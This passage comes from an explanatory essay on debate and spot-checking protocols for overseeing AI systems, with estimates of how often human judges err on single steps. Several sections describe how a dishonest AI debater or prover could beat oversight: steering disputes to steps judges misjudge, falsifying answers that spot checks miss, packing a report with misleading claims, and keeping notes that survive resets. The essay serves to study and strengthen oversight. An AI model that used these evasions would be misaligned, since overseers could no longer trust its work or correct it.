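queries to the judge's opinions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and Q = 1%, that is 63. The bound assumes that all the leaf questions are different and that the only way to learn the judge's answer is to ask. It counts the questions that Bob asks while preparing as well as those in the debate itself. A Bob who already knew where the flaw was could lead the debate straight to it, and one ruling would be enough.

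The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and has stronger guarantees, which hold for each individual question rather than only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob's winning strategy in the older protocol depends on Alice's. Bob's task is easier too, because he needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which parts of it are true.

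### When the judge at the leaf makes mistakes

Both theorems still assume an accurate judge at the leaf. In Li and colleagues' model, the judge is right by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' completeness proof contains a term for the difference between the judge's answer and the correct one, and sets it to zero.

Suppose instead that the judge gets each leaf wrong with probability e, in either direction. In the sampling protocol, an honest Alice then loses a run with probability e. A dishonest Alice reaches the leaf with a wrong answer with probability p, and loses if the judge is right. Otherwise her answer at the leaf is right, and she loses only if the judge is wrong. Her total chance of losing is

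p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, p can be as low as 1/64. If e is 5%, an honest Alice loses 5% of her runs and a dishonest one loses 6.4%.

An honest Alice loses about 15 of 293 runs with this judge and a dishonest one loses about 19, so a single loss doesn't prove that Alice lied, as it would with a perfect judge. Bob has to count losses over many more runs and compare the loss rate with a cut-off between those two rates. This table shows roughly how many runs he needs to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 1%, whether or not Alice is honest.

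| Judge's error rate e | Honest Alice loses | Dishonest Alice loses | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 293 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.4% | 5,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.3% | 13,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 20.9% | 40,000 |

The number of runs now grows roughly with the square of ρ^d. For a tree with six levels, a perfect judge needs 19,000 runs, and a judge who errs 5% of the time needs 21 million.

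If the errors are random, another solution takes much less work. Whenever the judge rules against Alice, Bob's accusation goes to seven more judges, and the loss counts only if most of them agree. At e = 5%, a majority of seven is wrong 0.02% of the time. About 310 runs, with about 420 rulings in total, are then enough to keep both kinds of wrong verdict below 1%.

Extra judges don't help if the errors are systematic. Bob then has to go back to counting losses, and he needs to know the judge's error rate e quite precisely. A loss rate of 6.4% could mean that Alice is lying to a judge who errs 5% of the time, or that she is honest and the judge errs 6.4% of the time. More runs cannot distinguish these two cases. Measuring e to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 test questions with known answers, and these must be as hard for the judge as the leaves in the debate.

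The judge's error rate also varies between arguments. Suppose the judge errs on 3% of the leaves in an easy argument and 8% in a hard one. A dishonest Alice with the easy argument loses 4.5% of her runs, while an honest Alice with the hard one loses 8%. Any single cut-off low enough to reject the dishonest Alice will also reject the honest one.

Separate rates for the two kinds of error make matters worse. If the judge falsely rejects with probability α and falsely accepts with probability β, a dishonest Alice loses with probability

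α + p(1 − α − β)

Suppose α is 5% and Alice puts her wrong answers on leaves where β is 95%. The second term is then zero, so she loses exactly as often as if she were honest.

A dishonest Bob can also cause trouble by steering an honest Alice towards a leaf that the judge is likely to get wrong, instead of picking sub-claims at random as the protocol requires. Software can prevent this by making the random choices itself, since Alice's earlier statements determine the weights. Her risk then depends on the judge's average error rate, with each leaf weighted by its chance of selection, rather than on the worst leaf. But an honest Bob who knows where the flaw is can then no longer go straight to it.

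In prover-estimator debate, the last ruling has the highest stakes. It can be worth up to 1, while an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff on a question of length 1,000 is about 0.001. Suppose a leaf is true and Bob gives it a 100% chance, but the judge errs 5% of the time. Alice can gain 0.05 on average, about 50 times the honest payoff, by saying that Bob's estimate is too high. Bob can avoid this by saying 95%, but then he is predicting the judge's answer instead of the truth. Honest debaters are safer, because repeating the completeness proof with a fallible judge shows that an honest Alice still comes out ahead if e is below about three quarters of τ, or 7.5% when τ is 10%.

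Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with an imperfect judge at the leaves. Two stronger models stood in for the judge, with a majority vote over several checks. Training barely changed the prover, whose average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The sub-claims often drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

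Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way the models learn, not to scale alone. Their evidence is limited. The main experiment used models with one billion parameters, and the largest model tested had eight billion, far fewer than today's leading systems. The debates were shallow, and no test included deliberately hidden flaws.

### Why strict proofs fare worst

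A limit on ρ excludes some true conclusions. With a limit of 4, Alice loses whenever her majority is smaller than two thirds, even if she has counted every paper correctly. A higher limit would let her win, but catching a dishonest Alice would take more runs.

Strict proofs are the worst case, because every step has to be right. Suppose Alice repeatedly splits a 1,024-step proof in half. The conclusion holds only if both halves do, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, and Bob's chance of exposing a single flaw is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, no better than checking one step at random. Even with a perfect judge, a 99% chance of finding the flaw takes about 4,700 runs, whereas the judge could check the whole proof in 1,024 rulings.

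Halving worked well in the 16-step multiplication because Bob could find the mistake himself. The original kind of debate therefore suits strict proofs whose flaws the debaters can find. If they can't find the flaw, the alternatives are to check every step or to find a different argument for the same conclusion.

Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem, similarly argued in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness. A short unstable argument may be easier to check than a huge stable one, because what matters is how quickly a search of the tree reveals who is lying.

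Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an unstable argument stable if there is enough independent evidence for each answer at the bottom of the tree. Their construction adapts von Neumann's layers of voting, and the amount of evidence it needs for each answer multiplies with every level of the tree. The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. For example, three newspaper reports of the same event may all come from one news agency. If Alice relies on this construction, a mistake about independence threatens soundness as well as completeness.

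Stability is also not enough, because Alice must be able to answer the sub-claims. Irving pointed out in the same discussion that one can rewrite a calculation algebraically so that it always produces plenty of independent evidence. If Alice didn't have to know the answers, this trick would make almost any argument technically stable.

Nobody yet knows how many practical questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the earlier human experiments might have avoided some difficulties by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that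 would look like.

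## What if the judge is reliably wrong on some questions and nobody knows which?

Asking more judges does not correct a mistake that most of them share. If the designers of a debate know which questions cause such mistakes, they can keep those questions away from the judge, but often they won't know. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to make debates safe in that case, provided the mistakes are rare.

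### A limit on errors in unknown places

Irving starts with a long procedure that would give a safe answer if the judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. The one added assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, which specifies how often each possible question comes up.

If there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 5%, the judge may be wrong about any five of them every time, and these may be the five that matter most.

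### Letting Bob overwrite the judge

Irving's protocol also lets Bob pick a set of questions and replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes whenever one of them comes up. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

Suppose Alice claims that more than half of 100 studies are sound. The judge rules on each study, and ε is 5%, so Bob may overwrite five rulings. Only 48 of the studies are sound, but five of the others share a flaw that almost everyone overlooks. The judge would therefore count 53 sound studies, and Alice would win with a false claim. If Bob knows about the flaw, he can overwrite those five rulings, bringing the count down to 48. He doesn't have to persuade the judge, which might be impossible if the judge is sure the studies are sound.

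A dishonest Bob has the same power. If 53 studies are sound and the judge gets every one right, Bob can still overwrite five rulings and defeat a true claim.

| Studies that are sound | Judge's mistakes | Judge's count | Count after Bob's changes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Calls five flawed studies sound | 53 | 48 | Bob, rightly |
| 53 | None | 53 | 48 | Bob, wrongly |
| 58 | Calls five sound studies flawed | 53 | 48 | Bob, wrongly |
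| 61 | Calls five sound studies flawed | 56 | 51 | Alice, rightly |

The judge counts 53 sound studies in three of these cases, so nobody who sees only the judge's rulings could tell them apart. The protocol rejects all three claims, which excludes the false one but also two true ones.

To be certain of winning, Alice needs the judge to count at least 56 sound studies. If the judge may already have made five mistakes against her, she needs 61 studies that really are sound, because her margin has to cover both the judge's mistakes and Bob's changes. More generally, Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of the questions.

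The protocol protects against false claims only if ε is high enough. If 48 studies are sound and the judge wrongly approves eight others, Bob can correct only five, so the count is 51 and Alice wins with a false claim. Bob also has to know where the judge is wrong, so the protocol doesn't help with mistakes that Bob shares.

Real debaters have limited ability, so they can only consider sets of errors that they can describe compactly. Irving is unsure how much of the result would still hold under that limit.

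### Which questions count towards the limit?

The protocol is incomplete until someone chooses μ, which could describe either the questions people ordinarily receive or the questions trained debaters put to the judge. Irving points out that these may be very different.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 10,000 of a million ordinary questions, or 1%. If 60% of the questions in debates come from those 10,000, the judge is wrong on 60% of the questions in debates. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough for safety.

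The choice of μ also determines what Bob can do. If his allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, an honest Bob can correct all 10,000 mistakes, but a dishonest Bob can overwrite any 10,000 answers. A single debate might depend on only a few hundred answers, so Alice could hardly ever win against a dishonest Bob. If his allowance is 1% of the questions that come up in debates, Alice has a fair chance, but an honest Bob cannot correct a judge who is wrong on 60% of those questions.

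The judge's error rate in debates stays close to its error rate on ordinary questions only if debates contain a similar mix of questions. For example, if no question is more than five times as common in debates as it is ordinarily, a 1% error rate on ordinary questions means an error rate of at most 5% in debates. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters ask, but they may not know how common those questions ordinarily are.

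Whether the judge errs also depends on how the question is presented. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, argued that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push errors in a predictable direction. A judge might therefore answer a question correctly in a survey but get it wrong after hearing a skilled debater.

### A frozen copy of Bob

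Bob's set must specify what happens for every question that might come up. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible questions of 200 bits, so he cannot write out a list. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob's state after he has seen the question under debate. Irving calls the copy Cliff. The protocol then goes as follows:

1. Software draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff, for each one, whether to reject the judge's answer. Cliff may reject at most a fraction ε of them.
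2. Alice and Bob hold their debate. Whenever a question goes to the judge, the software also asks Cliff about it.
3. If Cliff rejects the judge's answer, Bob may set the answer himself.

The software resets Cliff to the saved state after every question, so Cliff's reply cannot depend on what else has come up. Using separate copies in cross-examination has the same effect. Alice and Bob know what Cliff will reject, so Alice can avoid those questions if she has another way to make her case.

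Checking how often Cliff rejects answers takes no human judgement, so the sample can be large. In a sample of 10,000 questions, Cliff would reject about 500 if the rejection rate were 5% and about 600 if it were 6%. A cut-off of 550 rejections distinguishes these two rates correctly at least 98% of the time.

Irving acknowledges a gap in this version. An honest Cliff must work out which of the judge's answers would be wrong anywhere in the debate before Alice has made her argument. Irving suggests that Bob might build up his set gradually as the debate moves down the decomposition tree, but does not know how to make this work, because different branches may ask the same question. For instance, Bob might assign 3% of his allowance to one branch and 2% to another, then find that both depend on whether a certain trial was properly randomised. If he treats the branches separately, he may reject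 the judge's answer in one and accept it in the other.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One is that experiments may be unable to measure ε. Measuring how often people are wrong requires knowing the right answers, and for many of the questions a debate would ask them, they are the only source of answers.

Irving replied with two ways to choose ε. Where more resources make answers more accurate, researchers can compare an ordinary judge with a team that has more expertise and time. This gives some information about ε if they also know μ, but Irving says μ is hard to know. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on a useful task and then lower it slightly, though Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing".

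Both methods leave part of the problem unsolved. A team of cardiologists can reveal a general practitioner's errors, but not a mistake in the textbooks they all learned from. The other method finds the largest error rate the task can tolerate, but the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

Dai's other objection is that Bob can use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter. Dai imagines replacing the human judge with a black box that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, but μ gives all programs equal weight. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice then struggles to win unless she can prove her claim without the black box.

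Irving's reply did not address this objection. Dai asked whether Bob picks his set after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff, Bob does. If he had to choose beforehand, a dishonest Bob could not concentrate his set on one topic, but an honest Bob would have to know the judge's mistakes on every topic.

Another response is to calculate the error allowance only over the questions that the argument uses. If the argument uses 1,000 questions and the allowance is 1%, Bob can overwrite ten answers instead of all 1,000. This requires a stronger assumption about the judge, who must be mostly right within each argument and not just on average over all questions.

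### Spot-checking a single AI system

Counting errors within one computation also makes it possible to do without Bob. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. If a changed answer leads to different later questions, they determine the new questions before counting further changes. Fractional block sensitivity, from the previous section, is a more flexible measure of the same kind of stability.

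Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle represents human judgement, for the same reason that Li and colleagues distrust narrow majorities.

In Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol for robust computations, an AI system acts as the only prover:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question, together with the answer that the judge would give.
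2. She sends a short fingerprint of the record. She cannot alter the record later without changing the fingerprint.
3. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the result she claims. Software checks this proof.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge answers the same questions.
5. The judge accepts the result if all the answers match.

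If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false, because a robust computation would otherwise have given the right result. A random sample is therefore likely to include a false answer. The sample size doesn't depend on the length of the computation. At ε = 5%, the sample is 40 answers, whether the computation uses 1,000 human judgements or a million.

The cryptography is secure only if the prover's computing power is limited. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these need more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

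### When honest answers don't match

Take a computation with 1,000 judgements and ε = 5%. A prover with a false result has falsified more than 50 answers, so each random check has a better than 5% chance of finding one. With 59 checks, the chance of catching her is at least

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, as an oracle does. Suppose instead that a fresh human answer differs from the recorded one 2% of the time, even when the prover is honest. The chance that an honest prover fails at least one check is then

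1 − 0.98^59 ≈ 70%

The judge therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and telling the two provers apart takes more checks. An honest prover's answers fail to match 2% of the time. If a dishonest prover has falsified 5% of her answers, the rate is

0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.8%

With 200 checks and a limit of seven mismatches, the honest prover passes 95% of the time and the dishonest one fails about 97% of the time. The judge now answers more than three times as many questions, but only a fifth of the 1,000.

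If the mismatches are random slips, it again takes fewer human answers to put each one to a majority vote. With five more people voting on each mismatch, an honest prover needs about 65 human answers on average and fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

Suppose the judge is reliably wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions. A prover who records the true answers disagrees with the judge on those 30, so she fails the strict version of the 59 checks 83% of the time. To be sure of passing, she has to record the judge's mistakes as correct answers.

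The computation is robust, so replacing the 30 mistaken answers with true ones would not change its result. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict even though nobody knows which answers are wrong.

The margin must also cover false answers from the prover that the spot checks might miss. She could falsify up to 5% of the answers and still have a fair chance of escaping the checks, and the judge may be wrong on another 3%. The result is therefore guaranteed to be true only if it would stay the same when any 8% of the answers changed. Alice needed a double margin in the example of the 100 studies for the same reason.

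### Why a single prover needs a robust computation

The restriction to robust computations is hard to avoid. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no single-prover protocol can check every computation that uses an oracle while querying the oracle far fewer times than the computation does. This remains true if the prover and the judge exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to guard against cheating by provers with limited computing power.

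The proof uses a random oracle, whose answers are like coin tosses recorded in advance. The hard computation is finding the parity of these answers, which changes if any single answer changes.

Suppose there are 1,000 answers and the judge asks for 100 of them. A dishonest prover picks one answer at random, pretends it is the opposite, and otherwise behaves honestly. Unless the judge asks for that answer, the exchange looks exactly like an honest one in which the altered answer was the real one. The judge has at most a 10% chance of asking for it. A judge who always accepts true claims will therefore accept this false one at least 90% of the time. The judge would have to ask about 667 questions to reduce that to one third.

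If an honest Bob can find the altered answer, he solves the problem by pointing to it, and the judge then needs to ask only one question.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible oracle. Human answers have patterns, though, and a protocol might be able to exploit them. Chen and colleagues show how this can work when all the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, which is a fairly simple formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so a false set of answers is wrong almost everywhere and one random question is enough to expose it. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

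Another way around the theorem is to have the oracle sign its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a protocol in which the oracle, for example a physician, digitally signs each judgement. The prover can then show that every answer she used came from the physician, and the computation need not be robust. But the physician still has to make every judgement the computation uses, so the protocol saves work for whoever checks the result but not for the physician. A signature shows only that the physician gave the answer, so if the physician is reliably wrong on a question, the signed answer is wrong too.

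### Rewinding the prover

The cryptographic fingerprint stops the prover from changing her record once she knows which entries the judge will check. A judge who controls the computer that runs the prover can prevent this more simply. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) save the prover's state once she has fixed her answers. They ask about one entry, restore the saved state, and ask about the next. The prover cannot use earlier questions to adapt her replies because she does not remember them. Irving's protocol resets Cliff for the same reason. The method fails if the prover can leave notes for herself where the reset does not erase them.

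This protocol also needs on the order of 1/ε human answers, and it is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small AI model that saw only six pixels of an image at a time and named the right digit in 59.4% of random views. The computation determined whether more than half of the views of an image supported a given digit.

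The majority was much more reliable than the individual views. In a typical case, about 30% of the answers could change without affecting the result. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the protocol still needed only 74 to 80 of the judge's answers. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

The test shows that the number of checks can stay constant as a computation grows, but it was an easy case. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images on which the majority was already correct and fairly robust. The views were random, whereas debaters would choose the most misleading ones. For a simple majority, the judge could have estimated the result by sampling about 80 views, without a prover. The protocol is useful when the computation processes the answers further or when later questions depend on earlier ones, and the test included neither.

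### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough. One of their examples, an AI system that writes a legal contract, shows the difficulty, because a good contract must be correct in every passage. If the judge rules once on each of 40 passages, changing a single ruling turns acceptance into rejection.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps only a little with the contract. If five people judge each passage, there are 200 answers, and changing three of them (1.5%) is enough to reverse the result. If 101 people judge each passage, it takes 51 changes out of 4,040 (1.3%). Adding people raises the number of answers that must change, but it also raises the total number of answers that could be wrong.

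No other way of combining the answers can do much better. However the judges divide their effort, at least one passage gets no more than 1/40 of the answers, so changing 2.5% of the answers can always make a good passage look bad. With ε below 2.5%, the protocol needs more than 80 spot checks, while reading the whole contract takes only 40 rulings. As with strict proofs in the sampling protocol, spot-checking saves no work when every part has to be right.

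Even a robust computation needs a judge who is mostly right about the questions in it. The computation is fixed in advance, so the prover has less control over the questions than Alice has in a debate. But if the AI system also writes the document under review, it can still influence them a good deal. It could fill a report with the kind of claims people tend to misjudge, and the judge might then be wrong about 30% of the report but only 1% of ordinary documents.

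## How often do people err when they judge a single step?

The error rates in the calculations so far were assumptions. Measuring real error rates requires steps whose correctness researchers already know and people willing to judge hundreds of them. A few experiments have done this with film reviews, legal arguments, medical answers and mathematical solutions, though most were not designed to study debate.

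### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought, a research organisation, ran the experiment closest to the theory and described it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). An expert, meaning someone who had read a whole Roger Ebert film review, wrote a claim about the review that was clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence either way. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built a small decomposition tree to support it, with sub-claims supporting the main claim and short quotations from the review supporting each sub-claim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

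Each judge saw one step without the rest of the tree or the review. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations for and against it. The analysis covers 49 trees with 207 steps in total, and an average of 7.5 people rated each step. The main claim was true in 24 trees and false in 25.

Ought combined the ratings for each step by taking the value at a chosen percentile, and passed the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

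When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. Seeing the arguments helped, but the results depended heavily on the percentile and threshold.

| Rule for passing a step | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 23% | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 12 of 24 (50%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
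| Median above 75% | 18 of 24 (75%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |

The rule in the top row classified 69% of the claims correctly, but Ought chose it after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new trees. Accuracy was 65% with simpler trees, which had quotations but no sub-claims, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting the claims further helped.

These error rates are for whole trees, which averaged 4.2 steps. Under the middle rule, rejecting half of the true claims corresponds to a false-rejection rate of about 15% per step, if errors are independent and equally common on every step. If each false tree also contained exactly one bad step, the judges' combined rating passed that step about 60% of the time. Both figures are rough, and the first partly reflects badly built trees, since Ought found that experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims.

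Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe the steps, with an average rating above 50% for most of them, including many that supported false claims. Averaging the ratings would therefore have accepted more false claims. The judges still recognised some bad steps. In nine of the 25 false trees, at least one step had a 25th-percentile rating below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true trees.

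The experiment was small and exploratory. Ought's employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the experiment's purpose, and picked claims that suited trees of this size.

### What a judge misses without the context

Ought examined the nine false claims that the middle rule accepted. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also contained steps too complex to judge easily.

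One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None of them linked the reviewer's excitement to the political statement, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could use only quotations from the review, and so could not point out this gap.

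In other cases the quotations were misleading on their own. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was insulting immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. According to Ought, many false claims were more than 60% likely given a short quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

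A judge who believes such a claim has reasoned well from the evidence provided. The remedy is to show judges more text. Sometimes 300 characters instead of 200 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of about 5,000 characters. Asking more judges would not help, because they would all see the same quotation and most would draw the same conclusion.

Missing context also causes false rejections. In one review, a paragraph sympathetically describes the indignities a character suffers, but no sentence in it says that the film was good. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but it is hard to show this with a few short quotations. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections of true claims.

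In an ordinary debate, Bob can explain the missing context in his own words, as he did with the expedited passport. Ought's judges had a harder task in this respect, and Ought suggested letting rebuttals make claims and support them with evidence. But if Bob must explain half the review before a judge can rule on one sentence, splitting the argument saves little work.

Mathematics is easier to divide because one can usually list what a step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which an AI model identifies the earlier steps that a step relies on and checks the step's logic against only those. The method also distinguishes a step that is wrong in itself from one that builds on an earlier mistake. A judge who sees only the second kind of step and its premises should accept it, so Bob has to point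 to the original mistake.

### How well experts find flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers with known errors for research on debate and similar methods. The datasets cover medical exam questions, mathematics, science, Python programs, and a mixed set of arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict logical grammar. Clinicians, US attorneys, programmers, scientists and experienced Lojban speakers checked the material. AI models made some of the errors unprompted and planted others deliberately. People reviewed the planted errors and sometimes rewrote them to make them harder to spot.

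At least two experts reviewed every sentence of the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, so these reviews come closest to rulings on single steps. Recchia and colleagues also measured how well experts could distinguish correct sentences from flawed ones. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports accuracy separately for correct and flawed items, which gives the error rate for each.

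| What the experts judged | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in legal arguments | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 1.2% | 13.3% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Python programs | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| Long answers to hard medical questions | 8.1% | 55.6% |

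In every row, the experts missed flaws more often than they raised false alarms, so their errors hurt soundness more than completeness. But false alarms still matter when every step must pass. At the attorneys' false-alarm rate of 3.6%, a correct argument of 20 sentences would pass only 48% of the time.

The overall error rates for single sentences were 10.5% in law, 7.7% in Lojban and 8.9% in surgery. All three are above the 7.5% that an honest Alice could tolerate in the earlier example of prover-estimator debate.

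The real error rates are probably higher, because the test left out sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed. These made up 16% of the sentences about Lojban, 20% of those about surgery, and 17% and 23% in the two areas of law. If the clinicians were right only half the time on the excluded surgery sentences, their overall error rate would rise from 9% to about 17%. A dishonest debater would have an incentive to steer the dispute towards such sentences.

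The medical answers show how high the error rate can be when questions are selected for difficulty. The researchers picked questions so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Clinicians then reviewed the model's answers. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Individually, they still accepted more than half of the flawed answers. Many of the questions were also hard for the clinicians, whose own answers matched the official ones only 51% to 59% of the time.

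Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, then agreed with the model less often (down from 69% to 58%) and with the official answers more often (up from 46% to 58%). The others, who split a second review of the set, did not change noticeably. A judge's error rate may therefore depend on how much the judge trusts the debaters as well as on the step being judged.

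Experts were less successful at saying what was wrong. The attorney rejected 82% of the flawed sentences but gave the same reason as the reference annotation for only 59% of them. The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. Programmers identified the flaw in 26% of these, and the best AI model in 40%. Recchia and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong, which resembles belief bias. An AI model decided whether two descriptions of a flaw matched, and the low scores may also mean that experts describe the same flaw differently.

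The researchers tested eight AI models, all released in 2024 or 2025 and now well behind the leading systems. The best model found 80% of the flaws in the medical answers, compared with 34% for the clinician. In the legal arguments, the best model found 82%, compared with a human score of 59%. The best models and the experts were about equal on Lojban and surgery. In some fields, human judges may therefore be worse at finding flaws than the systems they supervise.

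### Labelling the steps of mathematical solutions

Steps should be easier to judge in mathematics, since each is either valid or not. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check ten solutions each to school-level word problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained an error.

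Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly and located the exact error 66.1% of the time. Because 90% of the solutions were flawed, they would have scored 90% by rejecting everything. Zhou and colleagues' overall results do not separate the two kinds of error, accepting a flawed solution and rejecting a correct one. Given the mix of solutions, the students must have accepted between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions, depending on how often they rejected correct ones.

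Other students saw the same reasoning as a diagram, with arrows showing which values each step used. They judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly and located 85.2% of the errors, in slightly less time. Their false-acceptance rate was between 5% and 16%. Two other interactive formats also led to better results than plain text. The error rate therefore depends on how a step is presented as well as on who judges it, and better software can lower it even with the same judges.

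University-level proofs are harder to judge. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two qualified mathematicians independently checked 180 AI-written solutions, with a reference solution to hand. They agreed on whether the solution was acceptable in 89.4% of cases. One of them must have been wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 5.3% per solution, and higher if they both misjudged any of the same solutions.

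When both rejected a solution, they agreed on the first wrong step only 52.8% of the time. Their choices were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time, so some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers divided the text into steps.

When a debate ends in a ruling on one step, two experts who agree that an argument is bad may still give opposite verdicts. Suppose two mathematicians reject a proof, but one says the first error is at step 5 and the other says it is at step 8. If Bob points to step 5, he wins if the first mathematician is judging and loses if the second is, because the second accepted that step.

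Large collections of step labels reveal less about human error than their size suggests, because their makers filter out unreliable work:

- *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) dropped about 20% of its data, which came from annotators who often disagreed with others or concerned ambiguous problems.
- *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which collected more than a million step labels, admitted labellers to its main phase only if they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.
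- *MathDebugger* (2025) excluded the work of anyone whose accuracy fell below 90%.
- *Hard2Verify* (2025) put each annotation through three rounds of human review, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

The filtered labels are more accurate, but they no longer show how often an ordinary labeller errs on a first reading. The effort spent on filtering also suggests that first readings were not good enough. Training debaters on a single quick ruling per debate would mean using the kind of labels that these projects reviewed or threw away.

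### Searching spreadsheets and code

Inspecting a spreadsheet or computer program also involves many small checks, and researchers have studied this work for decades. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), noted that reviewers find few of the errors in a spreadsheet even when looking for them. Across eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants, people found 63% of the errors researchers had planted. People working alone find about half of the errors in program code.

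The 37% miss rate for spreadsheet inspectors is worse than most of the results for experts judging single sentences. One likely reason is that inspectors have to search the whole spreadsheet and may never look properly at the faulty cell. In a debate, Bob points the judge to the step he thinks is wrong, so the inspection figures are a better guide to how well a judge finds errors when reading everything without help.

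When people do even a very simple task, such as a calculation or writing a line of code, they usually get it wrong between 1% and 5% of the time. The 1% error rate in many of the earlier examples is at the optimistic end of this range, even for a judge who only has to add two numbers.

### Whether errors fall on the same steps

The earlier formulas need to know whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on a few steps. Spreadsheet inspection offers a simple test. In one experiment, people working alone found 63% of the errors. If each error were equally easy to miss, three people together would find

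1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%

Groups of three actually found 83%. Their meetings only pooled the errors that members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had found alone. If the groups formed at random, differences in skill cannot explain the shortfall, so it mostly reflects errors that were hard for everyone. The figures would fit, for example, if 16% of the errors were impossible for anyone to find and each person found 75% of the rest. In that case, adding inspectors would never raise the total above 84%.

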